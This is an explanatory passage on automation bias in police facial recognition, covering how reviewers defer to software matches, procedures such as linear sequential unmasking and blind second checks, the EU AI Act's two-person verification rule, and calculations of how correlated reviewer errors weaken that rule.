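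People were wrong on 11 percent of the pairs that the computer got right, so they and the computer tended to fail on the same faces. This limits every arrangement that relies on the reviewer's judgement before seeing the computer's answer, because delaying the answer can't help a reviewer who would have mistaken the two people for each other anyway.

People abandoned a correct first judgement 16 percent of the time when the computer contradicted it, close to the figure in Hua's thesis. They changed a wrong one 59 percent of the time. They were fairly good at telling when to accept the computer's answer over their own, but they weren't sure of themselves. Those who rightly changed their answer were no more confident than those who ended up wrong.

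Kokje, Lermer and Gaube presented the same pattern at a conference, in *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching*. People agreed with the computer more when they requested its answer, less when they requested an explanation, and less when they saw its answer only after a disagreement. Overall accuracy was similar whether people asked for help or got it automatically. The researchers also said that people and AI together had beaten the AI alone for the first time. Accuracy was 93.2 percent together and 92.5 percent for the AI alone, a difference of about one correct decision in 150, which the later paper calls marginal.

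None of these participants was known to compare faces for a living, and the photographs of each man were taken minutes apart. Reviewers with poorer pictures might rely on the computer more, so delaying its answer could prevent more over-reliance.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists use a stricter version of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes its use with fingerprints. The examiner records the distinctive features of the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. After seeing the print, the examiner may change only certain parts of that record and must note every change.

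The linear approach is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner finds a detail in a smudged mark because the suspect's print has it. The FBI made this mistake when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of what investigators found about that error.

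An expanded version of the method covers all the information an expert receives. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, experts should see only what is relevant to their task. They should start with the evidence itself, then see the rest in order, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

Suppose a shop's camera films a man stealing a coat. Applied to the face search, the method might look like this:

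1. The reviewer sees only the still and records what is visible, such as a mole on the left cheek, how certain each detail is, and what the picture is too poor to show. If it shows too little to compare, the search stops here.
2. A colleague runs the search and passes on the candidates' photographs in random order, without scores, names or criminal records.
3. The reviewer compares the candidates with the still one at a time and records a conclusion and the reasons for it. The reviewer may reject all of them.
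4. The colleague reveals the scores and ranking. The reviewer may revise a conclusion, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change. The reviewer may not now add a scar to the description of the still because the top candidate has one.
5. The detective, who has not compared the faces, looks into the candidate's alibi and criminal record.

If the reviewer rejects candidate 14 in the third step, then accepts him in the fourth after learning that the software ranked him first, the file shows that the ranking changed the decision. A supervisor or defence lawyer can then ask whether it should have. In Robert Williams's case, there is no known record of what the examiner thought of the ninth face before seeing its rank.

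No published study seems to have tested this procedure on face searches. Stewart and Kukucka recommend it in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, but they tested only the bias. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) also tested only the bias, in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. They showed 195 people videos of someone walking down a corridor, then a face that might belong to that person. Before some of the faces, participants read that someone with exceptional face recognition ability had judged the face a match.

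When the face did belong to the person in the video, this statement made people faster, more confident and more accurate. Participants who were good at remembering faces were no less susceptible to it. The experiment supports the idea that an earlier verdict influences people, but a correct verdict helped them, and linear sequential unmasking would delay that help.

The method may also be hard to put into practice. *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how investigators could follow it at a crime scene. It should be easier to use in a face search, since software can hide a score, but a small police force may not have a second person free to prepare each list.

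### Removing scores and criminal records

Hiding the score is the only one of these proposals that researchers have tested directly with faces, and only with pairs of faces. Adding a score to the computer's answer made no detectable difference to accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, and raised accuracy by about one percentage point in those by Kokje and colleagues. So people would lose little accuracy without the score, but there is little evidence that they would catch more of the computer's mistakes.

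In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score. They compared this with showing only "match" or "mismatch", which gives the computer's answer but not how close the decision was. A reviewer who judges first and then sees the score, as in the procedure above, would satisfy both their recommendation and the advice to hide the score.

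The case for removing criminal records is stronger, because they swayed whom people picked in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. The researchers did not test a list without background information, so the benefit of removing the records is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The date of a candidate's photograph should stay, since it helps the reviewer judge whether ageing could explain a difference.

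### Shuffling the list and adding innocent faces

Shuffling the computer's ranked lists had mixed results with fingerprints and appears to be untested with faces. White and colleagues shuffled every list in their passport experiment, so they could not compare shuffled lists with ranked ones.

Shuffling also removes the ranking that helps reviewers decide where to look first, so it makes most sense for short lists, where they can compare every face properly.

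Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. They would serve the same purpose as the innocent people in an identity parade. This too seems untested with face searches.

The main benefit of adding known-innocent faces to candidate lists would be to show police forces how often reviewers pick innocent people, which forces currently have no easy way to find out. Suppose each list contains ten real candidates and ten known-innocent faces that look equally like the culprit. If reviewers pick a known-innocent face in 30 of 200 searches, they have probably also picked an innocent person from among the real candidates about 30 times.

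The estimate would be too low if the added faces were easier to reject. They probably would be, because the software picks the real candidates from millions of photographs, and a police force has far fewer pictures of people who had died by a given date. The added faces would also double the length of the list, and people make more mistakes with long lists.

### What hiding the answer costs

If an agency permanently hid the computer's answer, its reviewers would lose the help of a system that is often better at the task than they are. In the disagreement-only experiment, about 883 of every 1,000 first judgements were correct. Seeing where the computer disagreed led people to correct 58 mistakes and change nine correct judgements to wrong ones, a net gain of 49. NIST, the US standards institute, also got its best results by combining one examiner with one top algorithm.

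The published figures don't show how many of the nine spoiled judgements involved accepting a stranger as a match, which a police force would need to know before deciding whether the gain was worth it.

Delaying the computer's answer also takes time. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people in several studies took 5 to 6 seconds to judge a pair of faces when nobody hurried them. An officer at a passport desk would probably have time to judge the faces before seeing the computer's answer, but an officer watching several automated gates would not. These gates also open for travellers they accept without waiting for the officer.

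With live facial recognition, an alert reveals the software's answer, because the operator sees a pair of faces only when the software has matched them. Removing the score would not hide that answer. To hide it, the police would also have to show the operator pairs that the software had rejected, and the operator would have to check these extra pairs while the person on camera walked away. A reviewer checking an archive search the next morning would have time to do this.

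## Requiring a second reviewer, and the European Union's two-person rule

In Detroit, a second examiner and a supervisor must now approve a face match before detectives can use it. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, includes a similar safeguard and mentions automation bias by name.

### What the law requires

The AI Act sets extra requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. For these uses, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to trust the output automatically or too much.

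Article 14 imposes a duty to make awareness of automation bias possible, but it doesn't set a share of wrong matches that reviewers must catch. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the police force or company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't set a test of competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that compliance is hard to test because there are few usable standards and good oversight depends on context.

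Remote biometric identification, which includes most police face searches, has an additional safeguard. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

### Which face searches count

The two-person rule covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples.

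| Use | Remote identification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a burglar filmed by a security camera | Yes | The burglar takes no active part |
| Searching for offenders in stadium recordings after an incident | Yes | The visitors take no active part |
| Comparing a traveller at a gate with the photo in their passport | No | The gate only confirms a claimed identity |
| Also comparing that traveller with a criminal database | Yes | The system now searches for an identity |
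| Searching a database with a photo taken in custody | No | The suspect takes part in the photograph |
| Detecting suspicious objects at an airport | No | The system uses no biometric data |

The custody example leaves a gap, because a search of a large database can return a lookalike no matter how the police obtained the picture. A mistake is less likely with a sharp custody photograph than with a blurred still.

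### The exemption for police and border agencies

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Agencies whose mistakes can get someone detained can therefore be exempt, while a stadium operator cannot.

The police still face other limits. The Act bans live recognition in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as finding missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes. When police search recordings, Article 26 forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output" of the system. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need it to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked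 to the crime, so a search for an unknown shoplifter would probably be exempt.

The word "solely" has the same weakness as the New York police's assurance that a match is never the sole cause for an arrest, because a detective can satisfy either one by showing a witness the matched photograph.

### When the rules begin to apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved the date for face recognition to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

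The rules will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private stadium could therefore keep an old system unchanged and never need a second reviewer. The police could have until 2030 to comply, or could be exempt.

The amendment also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

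### Do two people resist a computer better than one?

Flight simulators provide the most direct evidence, and it is discouraging. Skitka's group found that students working in pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong recommendations as students working alone. Mosier and colleagues later found that automation bias persisted in professional two-person crews.

Dowsett and Burton reported in *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015) that pairs outperform individuals at comparing faces, and proposed pair work as a form of training. They did not study whether people resist a computer's wrong answer.

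The two findings are compatible. In the flight task, the gauges showed the correct answer, and the students' main problem was failing to look at them. A second person doesn't help if both rely on the computer, or if each assumes the other is checking. With faces, two people who look carefully may notice different things, such as a mole or the shape of an ear. A second reviewer is therefore more likely to help when the difference is hard to see than when nobody checks.

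### Averaging independent judgements

In fusion, two reviewers independently rate whether the faces show the same person, and the agency averages their ratings. On a scale from 1 ("sure they are the same person") to 5 ("sure they are different people"), ratings of 2 and 5 average 3.5, which leans towards "different". Averaging gives a confident answer more weight than a hesitant one, whereas a simple vote would count them equally.

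Software can take part too, once its score is on the same scale. If its measure of the distance between faces runs from 0.2 to 1.2, a distance of 0.9 becomes

1 + 4 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 3.8

In a 2018 study, Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one forensic examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than averaging two examiners. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed those data to find out when adding a person helps. The data came from 184 people, ranging from students to examiners, who each judged 20 difficult pairs of faces. The researchers also analysed an older test in which 73 people had 30 seconds to judge each of 84 pairs.

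The table gives average accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a same-person pair as more alike than a different-person pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Who judged | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Every person averaged with the software | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close to the software's accuracy averaged with it; otherwise the software alone | 0.969 | 0.975 |
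| People paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People paired to get the best overall result | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Pairing people at random helped in the 20-pair test, where individuals averaged only 0.796. But those pairs were still much less accurate than the software.

### When the machine does better alone

Averaging worked best when the partners were about equally accurate, whether both were people or one was software. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule. Someone slightly less accurate than the software can still improve the result because the two make different mistakes, which averaging partly cancels out. If the person is much less accurate, their mistakes outweigh this benefit.

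In the 84-pair test, people could be up to 0.092 less accurate than the software and still tend to improve its results. Someone who scored 0.855 could therefore help software that scored 0.947. About a quarter of the people made the result less accurate than the software alone. In the 20-pair test, the gap could be up to 0.188, but enough people exceeded it that including everyone reduced average accuracy.

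The advantage of choosing partners carefully is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers used the same answers to set the limits and to measure the benefit. They also picked the best human pairs after seeing everyone's results, and the smaller test had 16,836 possible pairs but only 20 questions. Some of those pairs must have looked good by luck. An agency would have to choose partners using one test and check the benefit on another.

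Software has also improved since 2015, when the algorithm in the 84-pair test was developed. The commercial algorithms that Edakoth and colleagues used missed no more than 1 percent of true matches on good photographs, even when set to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of strangers. Few people would come close to the software's accuracy on such photographs, though more might on blurred stills.

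Fusion also differs from the check the AI Act requires. In fusion, people judge every pair, including those the software would reject, without seeing its answer. A reviewer under the Act sees only an identification the software has already made. The gains from fusion therefore aren't evidence that two people approving the same match will be equally effective.

### What a second approval gains and costs

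A calculation shows what the two-person rule could achieve. Edakoth's untrained volunteers wrongly accepted 21 percent of false matches at the strictest settings, and accepted 67 percent of true ones. (The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. An agency that let doubtful matches through would have more false acceptances.)

If two such reviewers make their mistakes independently, both accept a false match 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4 percent of the time. If their mistakes are correlated, the chance is higher:

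chance that both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's chance of accepting the match, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. With p at 0.21 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 12.7 percent. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, because Edakoth and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers made the same mistake.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 reported matches, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong.

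| Approval needed from | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Wrong matches left, of 20 | Right matches left, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% | 4.2 | 657 |
| Two, with independent answers | 4.4% | 45% | 0.9 | 440 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 12.7% | 56% | 2.5 | 548 |

An independent second reviewer protects about three more innocent people but rejects 217 more true matches, or roughly 65 true matches rejected for each false one stopped. The first reviewer's ratio was about 20 to one. Both ratios are probably too high, since the true matches in the test were unusually hard to confirm. The police can also still pursue someone whose match was rejected if other evidence points to them.

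Averaging the two reviewers' ratings of likeness would lose fewer true matches than requiring both to approve. Suppose the reviewers are equally skilled and form independent impressions. If the agency sets the cut-off for the average rating so that 4.4 percent of false matches get through, signal detection theory predicts that it would keep about 52 percent of the true ones, compared with 45 percent when both reviewers must say "same". The Act doesn't seem to allow averaging, because it requires each of the two people to confirm the identification.

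### Why two reviewers make the same mistake

A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a match is more likely to approve it too. In the Maryland experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels attributed to a person swayed people about as much as those attributed to a computer. If a colleague's approval had the same effect as those labels and raised the second reviewer's error rate by six points, from 21 to 27 percent, both reviewers would accept 5.7 percent of false matches, compared with 4.4 percent if they worked independently. Fysh and Bindemann found a rise of 21 points among students who were told to check the labels. With an effect that large, both reviewers would accept 8.8 percent, twice the independent rate.

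Reviewers can also make the same mistake without ever communicating. Suppose a quarter of the false matches show near-doubles who fool 71 percent of reviewers, while the rest fool 4 percent. The average reviewer still accepts about 21 percent of the false matches. But two reviewers who have never met would both accept about half of the near-doubles (0.71²) and hardly any of the others. Together, they would both accept 12.7 percent of all the false matches, the same as with a correlation of 0.5.

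Face searches are likely to produce this pattern because the software selects people who look alike. Something similar happened in Robert Williams's case, where the examiner and the contractor both judged his resemblance to the same blurred image of a man.

Two reviewers may also both tend to trust the software. Each knows that it has reported a match, even if neither knows what the other decided.

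### What "separately" has to mean

The Act doesn't define "separately", but *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of its explanatory notes, suggests a light procedure. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the operator who ran the search. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and it could be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically.

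Such a log could show that two people pressed "confirm" a minute apart, but not whether the second person knew the first one's answer or compared the faces at all. In the Berlin control-room experiments, some people opened every reading they needed but didn't take in what the readings showed.

To be usefully independent, the second check should be a blind verification, in which the reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Hiding the first reviewer's name and comments isn't enough if only approved matches go on to a second reviewer, who can then tell that a colleague has already said "same". The agency would have to mix in some matches that the first reviewer rejected. This takes extra time, but it would also show how often the first reviewer rejects matches that a colleague would accept.

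Both reviewers should record an answer and their reasons before they talk. They could then discuss any disagreement, since studies cited by Phillips and colleagues found that discussing faces and averaging independent judgements improve accuracy by similar amounts. But the original answers should stay on file, especially if one reviewer is the other's boss. At least one reviewer should judge the faces before learning the computer's answer.

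Even a perfectly blind check does little to prevent mistakes when two different people look almost identical. Two careful, skilled reviewers who compare the same pair of photographs may both wrongly conclude that they show the same person, so their agreement shouldn't replace the search for other evidence.

An agency also can't assume that reviewers who know about automation bias will resist it. General warnings reduced errors only modestly in Vicente and Matute's experiments, which didn't involve faces.

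An agency can test whether its two reviewers judge independently by planting matches it knows are false. If each reviewer accepts 21 percent of 200 planted matches, independent reviewers should both accept about nine of them. If both accept about 25, the correlation is around 0.5, and the second review adds much less protection than it appears to. The agency could then compare blind and ordinary checks to see whether the reviewers are copying each other or being misled by the same faces.
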